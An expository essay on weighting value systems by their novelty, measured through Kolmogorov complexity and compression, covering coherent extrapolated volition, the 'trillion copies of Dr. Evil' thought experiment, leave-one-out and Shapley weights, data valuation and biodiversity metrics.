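# Compression-based measures of how distinct a value system is

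## Copies, majorities and the proposal to weight by novelty

An aggregation procedure is a rule that takes the value systems of many people and turns them into one verdict or one set of goals. An election is an aggregation procedure, and so is a panel of judges that averages its scores. A value system here means the goals, moral beliefs and priorities that a person holds or a group shares, along with the factual beliefs one needs to interpret them. (If someone's goal is to obey God, it matters a good deal which god they believe in and what they think he commands.)

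Any such procedure has to set how much each value system counts. The familiar method, headcount weighting, weights a value system in proportion to the number of people who hold it. A much less familiar method weights it by novelty, meaning the information in it that nobody could reconstruct from the other value systems. Under novelty weighting, a million people with the same outlook count for hardly more than one person, because the other 999,999 add almost no new information. The proposed way to measure novelty is compression, the technique that makes a zip file smaller than its contents.

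The proposal grew out of arguments about what goals a very powerful AI should have if it is to serve everyone and not only its makers. People in that debate often cite a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955, which *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) sets out. Suppose each person, and the combined result as well, chooses among gambles consistently in the sense of expected utility theory. Suppose also that whenever everyone prefers x to y, the combined result prefers x too. Then the combined utility of an outcome x has to be a weighted sum,

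U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x),

where Uᵢ(x) is how good person i finds x, and each weight wᵢ is a fixed number that does not depend on x. The theorem leaves the sizes of the weights open. Headcount weighting makes them all equal, so a view that a thousand people hold enters the sum a thousand times. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) has a concrete version: each person rates outcomes between 0 and 1, nobody can add more than 1 to the total, and the text likens this to "one person, one vote." Weighting by novelty would set the weights by content instead. Neither setting is neutral. As *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025) points out, different methods of aggregation plausibly benefit different people and different values, so picking a method is already a value judgement.

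### Equal weight in coherent extrapolated volition

The discussion began with coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), an aggregation procedure that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed as a goal for a future superintelligence. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky 2004) gives the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, unaware that the diamond is in box B. In a clear sense, Fred wants box B. Extrapolating someone's volition means working out what they would want if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the person they wish they were, and had done more of their growing up with everyone else. The AI would do this for all of humanity and act only where the extrapolated wishes cohere, meaning that many strongly agree and few strongly conflict.

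Readers usually take CEV to give everyone equal weight. The 2004 paper doesn't use that phrase or give a formula for the weights, though much of it supports that reading. Yudkowsky writes that programmers are "ordinary shmucks" with no prior claim to a larger vote than anyone else. He strongly dislikes the idea of weighting people by wisdom and kindness, since it smacks of disenfranchisement. Coherence goes up as more people agree, but he denies that it is a simple majority vote. The strength and clarity of preferences also count, so a minor, muddled preference of 60% of humanity might lose to a strong, unmuddled preference of 10%. A muddled preference is self-contradictory, like that of a man who will complain whether or not he gets a banana.

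Later statements are more explicit. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a wiki page that Yudkowsky and others edited, describes a small imaginary population whose volitions the AI extrapolates "with equal weight", and repeats that the result need not be a majority vote. It argues for starting from living humans, rather than mammals or the dead, largely because this is the simplest line people could agree on. *Aligned to whom?*, a page on the site for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It*, likewise recommends all living humans as a default for coordination and says that this is not an ideal. A commenter on the Arbital page doubts that the line is so obvious. The commenter's alternatives, none of which involves novelty, are to weight people by their current influence in the world, or to include everyone who ever lived, the people who would have existed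 in future generations, or every creature whose wishes one could plausibly extrapolate.

### A trillion copies of Dr. Evil

Counting heads works badly if someone can manufacture heads. Wei Dai (2010), in *Hacking the CEV for Fun and Profit*, described how to do it in a very short story on the forum LessWrong. The year is 2045 and Dr. Evil is about to lose the race to build the first superintelligence. His rivals will start CEV in a week. He can scan and emulate brains, though too slowly for the emulations to help him catch up. Then he reflects that CEV gives all humans equal weight and that an emulated human, or upload, surely counts as human. A trillion copies of himself would leave everybody else with less than 1% of the weight. (With nine billion other people alive, their share would be 0.9%.)

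He has storage for only a few hundred uploads, so he compresses them. A trillion identical copies, once compressed, take up hardly more room than one. Fearing that CEV might not treat identical copies as separate individuals, he also gives each copy a unique experience before adding it to the archive. The archive still just fits because the copies share almost all their information.

In the comments, Wei Dai explained that he meant the story as evidence against preference utilitarianism, the view that one should satisfy people's preferences as far as possible. He granted that CEV is different, but said the hack exploits two principles they share: giving people what they want rather than what you think is good for them, and giving each individual equal weight when people want different things.

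The hack might not work against CEV as the 2004 paper describes it. One commenter pointed to the paper's safeguards. Yudkowsky wanted countering coherence to be easier than creating it, and he required more consensus for steering the world into a narrow outcome than for ruling one out. That might hinder Dr. Evil if the remaining 1% object strongly. But his copies agree about as strongly and clearly as minds can, and a rule that let 1% block them would let any small, determined group block nearly anything. Others hoped that extrapolation would improve his character. The commenter Baughn replied that it is safer to assume he would still be evil after sufficient reflection. A third hope was that a trillion copies who each want to rule would cancel each other out, but this works only if Dr. Evil cares about ruling in person, rather than just about the world going his way.

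CEV can't be left to solve the problem itself either, because the rule for handling copies has to be in place before volitions are added up. The 2004 paper defers the question of who counts as an individual. It proposes starting with the billions of people alive and letting their collective volition decide whether the next round should extend citizenship to chimpanzees. If the copies are in the first round, they are the majority that decides. Another commenter, Blueberry, pointed out that once the hacked humans are included, it is too late to remove them, because they outvote everyone else. Scott Alexander ran into the same problem when he suggested that the AI commit in advance to destroying the clones of anyone who cloned himself a trillion times, on the ground that this commitment would increase utility. Wei Dai asked whose utility, given that Dr. Evil held 99% of the total, and Alexander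 withdrew the argument.

Commenters in the thread suggested several ways to exclude the copies from the start. Blueberry proposed beginning with biological adults only, leaving out uploads, duplicates, the mentally ill and, to be safe, anyone whose conception involved a laboratory. NancyLebovitz objected that this excluded people who do not perceptibly differ from others. Another suggestion was to extrapolate every human who could exist, so that adding many similar minds would gain nothing. That requires a definition of a human mind. If the definition is based on distance from a prototype, whoever picks the prototype determines the outcome, and if the prototype is the average of existing humans, Dr. Evil's copies shift the average towards him.

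Someone also proposed freezing the population at an earlier date, such as the year 2000. But that would arbitrarily reward the groups that had the most children between 1900 and 2000. I think this objection is the most useful remark in that part of the thread, because it shows that the problem also arises outside science fiction. Differences in birth rates change the makeup of a population over generations, as Dr. Evil's copies do in a week.

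### Counting an outlook once

The replies that matter most for novelty weighting count the copies but try to limit their combined weight. Blueberry first considered weighting people by their hours of distinct experience, so that someone who has lived 300,000 hours (about 34 years) counts as one person and a clone with one unique hour counts as 1/300,000 of a person. Blueberry rejected this, arguing that ten trillion such clones would still outweigh humanity. In fact they would count as only about 33 million people, or half a percent of the world's population in 2010. The objection still holds, because Dr. Evil could match humanity's weight by making about two quadrillion clones.

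So Blueberry moved from experiences to aims. Two entities with the same utility function should count as one entity, whatever they have lived through. Dr. Evil could then gain weight only by giving his copies different aims, and they would no longer all want what he wants. A softer version lets each repetition of a wish count for a tenth of the one before. The original has weight 1, the first copy adds 1/10, the second adds 1/100, and the total

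1 + 1/10 + 1/100 + … = 1/(1 − 1/10) = 10/9

never passes 1.12, however many copies there are.

The strict version is easy to evade. Dr. Evil already made each copy slightly different to get round a rule against exact duplicates. He could do the same with aims by giving each copy its own favourite colour and leaving the plan for world domination unchanged. A trillion near-duplicate value systems would then count as a trillion distinct ones. The softer version holds up better because it applies to one goal at a time, but it needs a way to tell when two goals are the same.

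A rule that works by degree avoids that question. One commenter suggested weighting each mind by its divergence from the minds already scanned, "something like a reverse PageRank". PageRank is Google's method of ranking a web page higher the more that other important pages link to it. In the reverse version, a mind would count for less the more that other minds resemble it, so all the Dr. Evils together would get slightly more than one vote. The commenter recognized that outliers would gain a great deal of influence, and wondered whether outliers in all directions might cancel out. They might when eccentrics want opposite things, but not on a question that only one eccentric cares about. As worded, the proposal also makes a mind's weight depend on when it is scanned. The first Dr. Evil or the first Methodist would get a full vote, and later ones would get less.

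Tiiba answered by imagining an election run this way, with one vote per party, in which "the time cubists would get only slightly less influence than the Democrats." (Time Cube was a website whose author claimed that each day is really four simultaneous days.) In an invented example, 40 million people who all vote alike outnumber 40 cultists who all vote alike by a million to one. Under Blueberry's series, where each repetition is worth a tenth of the last, each group's votes add up to about 10/9, and the two totals first differ in the fortieth decimal place.

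A commenter who summarized the thread's countermeasures noted the same fault, that normal human majorities become minorities too. This is the main difficulty with all these rules, because Dr. Evil's archive and a real majority are both large numbers of minds with a lot in common, and a rule based on content alone treats them the same way. JoshuaZ asked whether identical twins who grew up together should get slightly less weight than two unrelated people. Baughn was inclined to discount similar individuals, but was unsure what to do about two people who live on opposite sides of the world and are almost identical by accident.

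One commenter in the thread noticed that Dr. Evil has an easier hack, which is to kill everyone who disagrees with him. Weighting by novelty would shift that incentive toward killing small groups with rare views. Killing the last forty holders of a rare creed would eliminate its weight, while killing half of a large, like-minded population would leave the weight of its outlook almost unchanged.

PhilGoetz objected that weighting by "information-theoretic measures of difference" would give insane people very heavy weight and homogeneous cultures very little, and that the basic precepts of Judaism, Christianity and Islam might each count as one person. A private delusion can be long, detailed and unlike anything anyone else believes, so such a measure would give it a large weight.

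### Bits, compression and description length

PhilGoetz did not specify a measure. The standard one comes from the theory of compression. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely, such as whether a fair coin lands heads. In a computer, a bit is a single 0 or 1. Compressing a file means rewriting it in fewer bits, from which a program can restore the original exactly.

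The Python instruction `print("HT"*500)` outputs a thousand letters that alternate between H and T. It is fifteen characters long, or 120 bits at eight bits a character. A record of a thousand real coin tosses, beginning HTTHHHTH, almost certainly has no such short program, so a program that outputs it has to spell out the tosses, which takes about a thousand bits. This is because there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible records but fewer than 2⁹⁹⁰ programs shorter than 990 bits, so fewer than one record in a thousand can be shortened by more than ten bits.

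The description length of a string x, also called its Kolmogorov complexity and written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x. It is small for the alternating string and large for the coin tosses. It depends somewhat on the programming language, or reference machine, used to measure it. For anything that is not already a string, such as a person's values, it also depends on the encoding, which is how that thing is written as a string.

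K(x | y) is the length of the shortest program that outputs x when given y as input. Let y be the record of a thousand coin tosses. If x is the same record, the program only has to copy its input, which takes a few bits. If x differs from y in one toss, the program must also specify which toss, which takes about ten more bits, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. If x is a record of a thousand new tosses, y doesn't help, and the program needs about a thousand bits. The novelty of a value system x is K(x | others), where "others" means all the other value systems.

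A value system can be complex without being novel. The Alignment Forum's *Complexity of value* describes the thesis that human values have high Kolmogorov complexity, so a few simple rules can't summarise them. That may well be right, but a person's values could still have almost no novelty if their neighbours share them.

Dr. Evil's archive is a good test case because we know from the story how far it compresses. The following estimate is not from the thread. The archive has room for a few hundred uploads, so a trillion copies can fit only if the unique part of each takes up less than a billionth of the space of a whole upload. Together, the copies contain no more information than a few hundred uploads. If weight followed information, Dr. Evil would drop from 99% of the total to the weight of a few hundred people at most. This somewhat overstates the rule's effect, because ordinary people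 also overlap with one another, so their weights would shrink too and his relative weight would be higher. On the other hand, what is unique to each copy is a stray experience and not a value, so an encoding that recorded only value systems would leave most of it out and reduce his weight to roughly that of one person.

Forum users have since explicitly proposed giving little weight to voters who closely resemble the others, as a defence against people who pack a vote with copies of themselves. A faction can get around this by keeping the traits that matter to its cause and randomising the rest, such as favourite colours, so that its members look diverse.

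### Compactness in Coherent Aggregated Volition

Compression also appears, in a different role, in *Coherent Aggregated Volition*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel's rival to CEV (Goertzel, 2010). Goertzel disliked CEV's use of extrapolation. If Fred wants to marry Susie, and an AI works out that a wiser Fred would not, Goertzel would be extremely wary of the AI telling Fred what he really wanted. His own procedure takes people's goals and beliefs roughly as they are. He calls a set of goals and beliefs a "gobs" and assumes some measure of distance between gobses. The procedure searches for a single gobs that does well on four criteria: logical consistency, compactness, average similarity to the gobses in the population, and the evidence for its beliefs.

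Compactness is similar to short description length, but Goertzel asks for it in the combined result and does not use it to decide how much each person's gobs counts. His criterion can even conflict with weighting by novelty. If nine people share an outlook and a tenth has a long and unusual creed, weighting by novelty favours the tenth, because nobody could reconstruct that creed from the other nine. Under Goertzel's criteria, working the creed into the result makes the result less compact and brings it closer to only one person in ten.

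The procedure also doesn't keep Dr. Evil out, at least on the natural reading. Averaging similarity over people counts every copy separately, so a trillion copies would pull the average towards themselves. One could average over distinct gobses instead, since Goertzel leaves the manner of averaging open. It is one of several free parameters, along with the computational model used to measure compactness, and he regards this freedom as a feature. Different groups could apply the method and argue for different settings.

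### How little there is to go on

Very little has been written directly on weighting value systems by novelty. The suggestion to weight minds by divergence takes up five sentences in a comment thread, and PhilGoetz's objection takes up two. Nobody in the thread defined the measure of divergence or tried it on real data, and there seems to be no academic paper that proposes K(x | others) as a weight in an aggregation procedure. A proper assessment has to borrow from information theory, the mathematics of diversity, social choice theory and moral philosophy, mostly from work on other problems.

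Some academic work comes close to this proposal. *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (Herrmann and Schmidhuber, 2026) uses Kolmogorov complexity to define what makes a task or a set of data interesting, but it ties interest to the prospect of better compression in future, and its subject is self-improving systems, not whose values should count. *Replication Ethics* (2017) is closer. It raises the possibility that a set of very similar human lives has significantly less value than the same number of lives picked at random from the present population. But someone could accept this claim about the value of lives and still think that each of the people living them should have a full vote.

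## Turning novelty into a weight

The novelty of a value system x is K(x | others), but this definition is ambiguous when two people agree. In the leave-one-out weight, "others" means everybody else in the population, so two people with identical values each have a novelty of zero, because anyone could reconstruct either from the other. In the sequential weight, "others" means only the people counted so far, so the first of the two keeps a full weight and the second gets nothing. The "reverse PageRank" suggested in the comments on *Hacking the CEV for Fun and Profit* is a rule of this kind. The Shapley weight averages the sequential weight over every counting order, so the two people get equal shares.

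An invented example shows how much these rules differ. The calculations on it come from no published source. Four people each hold one value system, made up of separate blocks of information, and any two systems share a block either completely or not at all. All four systems contain the same 100-bit core, which might cover values such as not killing and keeping promises. A adds 20 bits of its own, B adds 40, and D adds 300 random bits. B2 is an exact copy of B.

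The four systems have separate description lengths of 120, 140, 140 and 400 bits, or 800 in all. A single program that outputs all four needs only 460 bits, because it contains the core and B's 40 bits only once. The three rules give people credit for those 460 bits in different ways.

### The chain rule

The three weights are related by the chain rule for description lengths, which Vitányi, Balbach and colleagues (2008), in *Normalized Information Distance*, state as

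K(x, y) = K(x) + K(y | x).

A program that outputs x, followed by a program that turns x into y, outputs both, so the pair's shortest description is never much longer than the sum on the right. It is harder to show that no joint description can be much shorter than that sum. The equation is exact only up to an error that grows with the logarithm of the pair's description length. For a million bits of content, that logarithm is about 20, so the error is about 20 bits times some constant. In a toy example of 460 bits, such errors would obscure the results, so the block model leaves them out. It also counts an exact copy as zero bits, though the instruction to copy takes a few.

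Applied repeatedly, the rule covers any number of systems:

K(x₁, …, xₙ) = K(x₁) + K(x₂ | x₁) + … + K(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁).

The terms on the right are the sequential weights. They add up to the left side, which doesn't depend on the order, so changing the order only moves weight from one person to another. The leave-one-out weight of x is its term when x comes last. When x comes first, its term is its whole description length K(x).

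### Leave-one-out weights and the erasure of twins

A system's leave-one-out weight is the number of bits by which the joint description shrinks when that system is removed. Without A, the description shrinks from 460 bits to 440, so A's weight is 20. Without D, it shrinks to 160, so D's weight is 300. Without B, it stays at 460, because B2 still contains everything that B did. B's weight is therefore 0, and so is B2's.

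B has twice as much distinctive content as A, but it loses all its weight because a second person holds it. Novelty weighting was supposed to make a million people with the same outlook count for hardly more than one. Under leave-one-out they count for less than one, because a single holder of B would have had a weight of 40 bits.

Small differences between the twins don't help much. If B and B2 each had five bits of private detail, such as a favourite colour, each would have a weight of 5 from that detail alone, and the 40 bits they both care about would still add nothing. Most convictions that matter in politics or religion have at least two adherents, so in a large population this rule would mainly measure private trivia.

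This problem is well known in data valuation, which measures how much each training example, or each seller's dataset, contributes to the accuracy of a machine learning model. The obvious method, called leave-one-out, is to remove the data and see how much accuracy falls. *A Marketplace for Data* (2018) points out that two sellers with identical data would each get a value of zero, however useful the data, and calls this "clearly undesirable". *Data Shapley* (2019) also rejects leave-one-out, because it fails the paper's conditions for a fair valuation. *Constraint-Data-Value-Maximization* (2026) gives a small artificial example with clustered data points, in which only the point with a cluster to itself has a leave-one-out value above zero. *When Does Data Value Reduce to Class Balance?* (Bai and Zhi, 2026) proves the general result for a model very similar to the blocks here. In that model,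 one example from a group contributes as much as the whole group, so once every group has at least two members, every example has a value of zero.

Leave-one-out weighting of value systems is also open to sabotage. Dr. Evil gains by copying himself under headcount weighting, but under leave-one-out he would do better to copy his opponents. If the holder of D created a single copy of A, A's weight would fall to zero and D would have all the weight. To do this to nine billion opponents, Dr. Evil would need nine billion copies, one of each person, instead of a trillion.

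A system can lose all its weight even when no other system duplicates it. Suppose X and Y each answer the same hundred yes-or-no questions at random. Z gives X's answer wherever Y says yes, and the opposite of X's answer wherever Y says no. Anyone who knows two of the lists can work out the third, so all three systems have a leave-one-out weight of zero. Yet no two lists share any information, because knowing one doesn't help predict either of the others. (Vitányi and colleagues use essentially the same construction to show that a single program, about as long as either list, can convert X into Y and also Y into X.) This kind of overlap doesn't fit the block model, in which information can only be redundant if two systems share it.

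### Who goes first

If we count the systems one at a time in the order B, A, D, B2, B gets credit for all 140 bits it contains because it comes first. A then adds 20 bits, D adds 300, and B2 adds nothing. The total is 460 bits, as the chain rule requires.

If D comes first instead, it gets 400 bits and B gets at most 40. Whichever system comes first gets credit for the core. Depending on the order, A's weight can be 20 or 120 bits, B's 0, 40 or 140, and D's 300 or 400.

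B2's zero matters much less here than under leave-one-out. B and B2 want exactly the same things, so B's 140 bits give weight to what they both want, even though B2's own weight is zero. Under leave-one-out, what they want gets no weight.

The rule still needs an order, and one candidate is seniority. Its great advantage is that copying gains nothing, because a copy made today comes last, adds no information, and takes no weight from anyone else. *Towards Data Valuation via Asymmetric Data Shapley* (2024) argues for something similar in data markets, where a firm could duplicate other people's copyrighted data and, under a rule that treats identical data identically, split the value evenly with them. It proposes that the valuation take account of which data derive from which. One can often find out who had data first, but this is harder with values, and the answer may not matter. The first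 people to hold most outlooks died long ago, and someone who arrives at an old creed by their own reasoning has not stolen it. Seniority would also give the whole core to the oldest person alive, who did nothing to earn it.

Another way to fix the order is to take whichever system adds the most at each step. This gives D 400 bits, B 40, A 20 and B2 none, though the twins B and B2 could be swapped. This order doesn't depend on history, but it assigns the core to the longest system, and D gets 87% of the weight.

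This greedy order is better suited to a different task, choosing a small panel that represents the whole range of views. Bai and Zhi studied the corresponding problem of choosing training examples. In one test, they chose ten examples to represent ten groups. The greedy method covered 9.7 of the groups, while picking the ten examples with the highest Shapley values covered only 6.0, because high-scoring examples often duplicated each other. The same could happen here because A, B and B2 have equal Shapley weights, as the next calculation shows. A panel of three chosen by Shapley weight might consist of D and the twins B and B2, leaving out A.

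### Averaging over all the orders

Since no order is obviously right, one can use all of them. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised this method in the early 1950s to divide the proceeds of a joint venture among its members. Each member gets the amount they add on joining, averaged over all the orders in which the group could have formed. For n value systems, the Shapley weight of x is

φ(x) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × K(x | S),

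where the sum runs over every set S of the other systems, including the empty set, and |S| is the number of systems in S. The fraction in square brackets is the proportion of orders in which exactly the members of S come before x.

Four systems have 24 possible orders. B comes first in 6 of them and adds 140 bits. In another 6 it comes later but still before B2, and adds 40 bits. In the other 12 it comes after B2 and adds nothing. B's average contribution is (6 × 140 + 6 × 40)/24 = 45 bits.

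When the blocks are separate, a shortcut is to divide each block equally among the people who hold it. Everyone gets 25 bits of the core. A keeps its own 20 bits, the twins each get 20 of the 40 bits they share, and D keeps its 300. A, B and B2 then have weights of 45 each and D has a weight of 325, for a total of 460.

Conservation biologists reached the same rule in a different way. In *Mammals on the EDGE*, Isaac, Turvey and colleagues (2007) wanted to measure how much evolutionary history would be lost with each mammal species. They took the length of each branch of the family tree in millions of years, divided it equally among the living species descended from that branch, and added up each species' shares. *Phylogeny-based metrics of biodiversity* (Wicke and Mooers, 2026) describes a theorem by Fuchs and Jin showing that this total always equals the species' Shapley value on a tree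 with a single root.

Biology has twins too, such as the pale-throated and brown-throated three-toed sloths, which separated only a little over a million years ago. The leave-one-out score for either species is therefore only about a million years, the history that it shares with no other species. But Isaac and colleagues' method gives each of the two 20.4 million years, because sloths of this kind have few other close relatives.

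One can also read the Shapley weight as an allowance for people who might not be there. Suppose each of the other three people is absent with probability p, independently of the rest. B contributes its own 40 bits if B2 is absent, and the core as well if all three are absent, so on average it contributes

40p + 100p³ bits.

If p is 0, this is B's leave-one-out weight of zero. If p is 1, it is B's full 140 bits. Averaging over p from 0 to 1 gives 40/2 + 100/4 = 45, the Shapley weight again. Wicke and Mooers report this result for species that may go extinct. Leave-one-out assumes that the other twin will certainly be there, which helps explain why it gives twins so little weight. *The EDGE2 protocol* (Gumbs, Gray and colleagues, 2023) replaces the average with an estimate of each species' actual risk of extinction, so a species scores higher if its close relatives are in danger.

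The usual case for Shapley's rule is that it is the only rule that satisfies four conditions: the shares add up to the total, members who always contribute the same amount get the same share, a member who never adds anything gets nothing, and if two ventures are combined, each member's share is the sum of their shares in the two. These conditions are attractive for dividing money, but the first matters less here. Only the ratios between the weights affect the result of a weighted sum, so it doesn't matter that the leave-one-out weights add up to 320 instead of 460. The objection to leave-one-out is that it gives the twins zero.

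Exact calculation also takes a lot of computation, because it requires the joint description length of every possible group, which means 15 groups for four people and more than a billion for thirty. *A Marketplace for Data* avoids this by drawing orders at random and averaging over the sample.

### What copying gains

Shapley weights still reward copying. Before B2 exists, three people share the core, so B has 40 + 33.3 = 73.3 of the 460 bits. Once B2 exists, B and B2 have 45 bits each, or 90 together. The copy adds no new information and the total is still 460, so the extra 16.7 bits come from A and D, who lose 8.3 each.

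If k people hold B, their camp has

40 + 100k/(k + 2) bits.

That is 100 bits for three people, 123 for ten and 138 for ninety-eight. With unlimited copies it approaches 140 but never gets there.

The gain is bounded because, in any order, only the first member of the camp to appear adds anything. The camp's combined weight is therefore the average amount that first member adds. Adding copies makes it more likely that one appears early. With enough copies, one comes first in almost every order and adds its full description length, so the camp's weight approaches its limit of 140 bits. A and D then nearly always come after a copy of B, so their weights approach 20 and 300 bits.

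This argument works without the blocks, as long as a system never adds more by joining later, when more of the others are already there. Description lengths have this property, apart from small errors. Bauwens, Gács and colleagues (2020) note in *Inequalities for space-bounded Kolmogorov complexity* that description lengths obey the same linear inequalities as Shannon entropy, the standard measure of the average information in a random source. Diminishing returns is one of those inequalities. The errors could still matter with enough copies. If the measurement gave every exact copy three stray bits, a trillion copies would add three trillion bits.

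Data markets have the same weakness. *A Marketplace for Data* describes two sellers with identical data who each get half the revenue. If one of them lists her data twice, she gets two thirds. Han, Wooldridge and colleagues (2020), in *Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games*, prove that the Shapley value is vulnerable to this kind of replication when returns diminish. In an experiment in *Collaborative Machine Learning Markets with Data-Replication-Robust Payments* (2019), an honest party supplied images of the digits 0 and 8, and another party supplied images of 2 and 8, then replicated its dataset up to four times. The replicator's combined Shapley value rose with each replica, and the honest party's fell. Both parties had eights, which correspond to the common core, and the replicator presumably took a larger share of the credit for them with each replica.

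Taxonomists sometimes do the same thing by accident when they split one species into several. Isaac and colleagues give the ruffed lemur a score of 19.8 million years as a single species. If it is split in two, each species scores 10.3, for a total of 20.6. The fork-marked lemur scores 38.33 as one species. If it is split into four, each scores 10.45, for a total of 41.8. The totals rise by only 4% and 9% because most of a mammal's score comes from branches that it shares with few other species. The comparison is rough, because the classification that splits the fork-marked lemur also splits many other primates.

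The formula for B's camp gives it k/(k + 2) of the core, which is its share of the population. So Shapley weighting divides the core by headcount, and only the rest by novelty. People may have far more in common than lemurs do, so suppose a thousand people share a core of 10,000 bits and each has 100 bits of their own. Each person starts with 110 of the 110,000 bits, or 0.1%. Someone who made unlimited copies of themselves would approach 10,100 bits, or 9.2%, which is about 92 times as much. In the four-person example, copying less than doubled the share. Getting half of the core would take 999 people with the same outlook, as many as everyone else put together, but someone able to make a trillion copies could easily exceed that number.

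The same property partly answers the complaint that novelty weighting turns ordinary majorities into minorities, because a majority gets most of the core under this rule. But if the core is large compared with everything that divides people, Shapley weights are close to headcount weights and may not be worth calculating.

*A Marketplace for Data* proves that when sellers are anonymous, no rule can both make payments add up to the full total and be safe against copying. This is less of a problem for values, because two people with the same values, unlike two sellers competing for money with the same data, have no reason to care how their joint weight is divided. So one could merge all exact copies first and give B's camp 73.3 bits however many people join.

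Merging works only on exact copies, and the bound of 140 bits holds only for them. Suppose a hundred people hold B, and each also has ten random bits that nobody else has. Their camp gets 40 bits for B, 98 for the core and 1,000 for the personal details, which makes 1,138 out of 1,460, or 78%. Each further member adds at least ten bits, so the camp's total can grow without limit.

### From bits to weights

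Each rule gives a number of bits, which we still have to turn into weights. The simplest choice is to use the bits themselves as the weights. The table compares this with two alternatives, all applied to the Shapley figures. The first four columns show each person's share of the total weight. The last three show the combined share of everyone who holds B when there is no copy, one copy, or no limit on copies.

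| Weight | A | B | B2 | D | B's camp, no copy | one copy | unlimited copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bits used directly | 10% | 10% | 10% | 71% | 16% | 20% | 30% |
| Bits divided by description length | 20% | 18% | 18% | 44% | 29% | 35% | 52% |
| Logarithm of (1 + bits) | 22% | 22% | 22% | 34% | 31% | 44% | 94% |
| Headcount | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 33% | 50% | 100% |

Using bits directly as weights favors volume. D gets 71% of the weight, and anyone with detailed opinions on everything would outweigh someone with a few firm principles. Vitányi and colleagues describe a similar problem with genomes. The *E. coli* genome has about 4.8 million letters, and that of its close relative *H. influenzae* has 1.8 million. The distance between them in bits mostly reflects this difference in length, so *H. influenzae* appears closer to a remote species with a genome about as long as its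 own.

Dividing each person's bits by the description length of their own value system removes this advantage for long-winded people. The weight is then the proportion of a system that the rule credits to its holder. A gets 45/120 = 0.375, B and B2 get 45/140 = 0.32 each, and D gets 325/400 = 0.81. A now counts for more than B, because both have 45 bits and A's description is shorter. But holding the core now lowers a person's weight, so the rule favours people fixated on one idea that nobody else shares. A fifth person, E, with none of the core and only a 10-bit obsession unique to them, would get 10/10 = 1, the highest possible score, and 35% of the total weight. If bits were used directly, E would have 2%.

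One could also divide novelty by the length of a person's written statement of their values, which would reward concise writing. Vitányi and colleagues reject plain length as a divisor for their distance measure because the direct distance between two things could then exceed the distance by way of a third, violating the triangle inequality. A weight doesn't have to satisfy that inequality, so their objection doesn't apply here.

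A logarithm shrinks large numbers much more than small ones. Isaac and colleagues used one in their score for endangered species, which is

ln(1 + distinctness) + (threat level) × ln 2,

where the threat level runs from 0 to 4. Applied to the Shapley weights, ln(1 + bits) turns 45 into 3.8 and 325 into 5.8. D's share of the total falls from 71% to 34%, which looks like a sensible way to stop one very long system from dominating.

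But the logarithm also removes the protection against copying. With unlimited copies, B's camp would approach 94% of the weight, compared with 30% when bits are used directly. This happens because the logarithm hardly changes small numbers: ln(1 + s) is very close to s when s is much less than 1. If a thousand people hold B, each has about 0.14 bits, and the logarithm only reduces the camp's total from 140 to 131. D's 300 bits belong to one person, so the logarithm shrinks them to 5.7.

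Biologists don't face this difficulty, because they use the score to rank species. Taking a logarithm doesn't change a ranking, so species come out in the same order as they would under (1 + distinctness) × 2^(threat level). Gumbs and colleagues have since dropped the logarithm and multiply distinctness by extinction risk. A weight in an aggregation procedure is different, because its size matters as well as its rank.

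One could instead merge the copies first and take the logarithm of each camp's weight. B's camp would then stay at 31% no matter how many exact copies it contained, but each near-duplicate would still count as a separate camp.

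## Measuring novelty with real texts and real compressors

The four-person example used stipulated description lengths, but no procedure computes K(x) for real texts. To show that K(x) is 5,000 bits, one would have to show that no shorter program outputs x. Some shorter programs run for a very long time without printing anything, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell which programs will ever finish, so we can't always rule out that a program still running will eventually print x.

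An upper bound is much easier to get. If gzip, a common compression program, shrinks a file to 5,000 bits, then those bits plus the unzipping program are a program that outputs the file, so K(x) can't exceed their combined length. Nobody can say how far below that the true value lies. *The similarity metric* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2004) gives the example of the first 10²³ binary digits of π. A program of perhaps 10,000 bits can print them, but they look random to a standard compressor, which would hardly shorten them.

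A compression-based measure of novelty depends on which patterns the compressor can use. *On Empirical Entropy* (Vitányi, 2011) describes the string 101010… in two ways. Under a model that only counts symbols, half are ones and half are zeros, so each takes a full bit to encode. A model that also uses the previous symbol can predict every digit, so only the string's length has to be recorded. Real compressors also differ a good deal. *An Introduction to Compression-Based Machine Learning* (Hurwitz, Raff and Nicholas, 2026) reports that gzip reduces one gigabyte of Wikipedia to about 323 megabytes and the best program reduces it to about 97, including the size of the program itself.

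Real compressors overstate different people's description lengths by different factors, which distorts the ratios between their weights. Suppose two people each give verdicts on ten thousand moral cases. One applies a single principle to the facts of every case, and the other goes by unconnected gut reactions. Given the facts, the first person's verdicts have a short description, as the digits of π do. A compressor that can't work out the principle would treat both lists as equally complex, so both people would get the same weight.

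### From pairs of files to whole populations

Most practical work in this area uses the normalized compression distance (NCD), which measures how different two files, x and y, are. It approximates an ideal quantity called the information distance, the length of the shortest program that can turn x into y and y into x. Vitányi and colleagues explain that this equals the larger of K(x | y) and K(y | x), up to a logarithmic error. Both directions matter because turning the *Mona Lisa* into a blank canvas takes only a few bits, while the reverse takes a great many.

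The *E. coli* and *H. influenzae* genomes showed how length can distort such a distance, so the next step is to divide it by the description length of the more complex file:

max{K(x | y), K(y | x)} / max{K(x), K(y)}.

This is 0 for identical files and 1 for files with nothing in common, apart from small errors. By the chain rule, K(x | y) is K(x, y) − K(y), and K(y | x) is K(x, y) − K(x). The larger of these is the one that subtracts less, so the top of the fraction becomes K(x, y) − min{K(x), K(y)}. Now every term is the description length of some file, and a compressor can estimate it. If C(x) is the compressed size of x, and C(xy) is the compressed size of x and y joined end to end, the result is

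NCD(x, y) = [C(xy) − min{C(x), C(y)}] / max{C(x), C(y)}.

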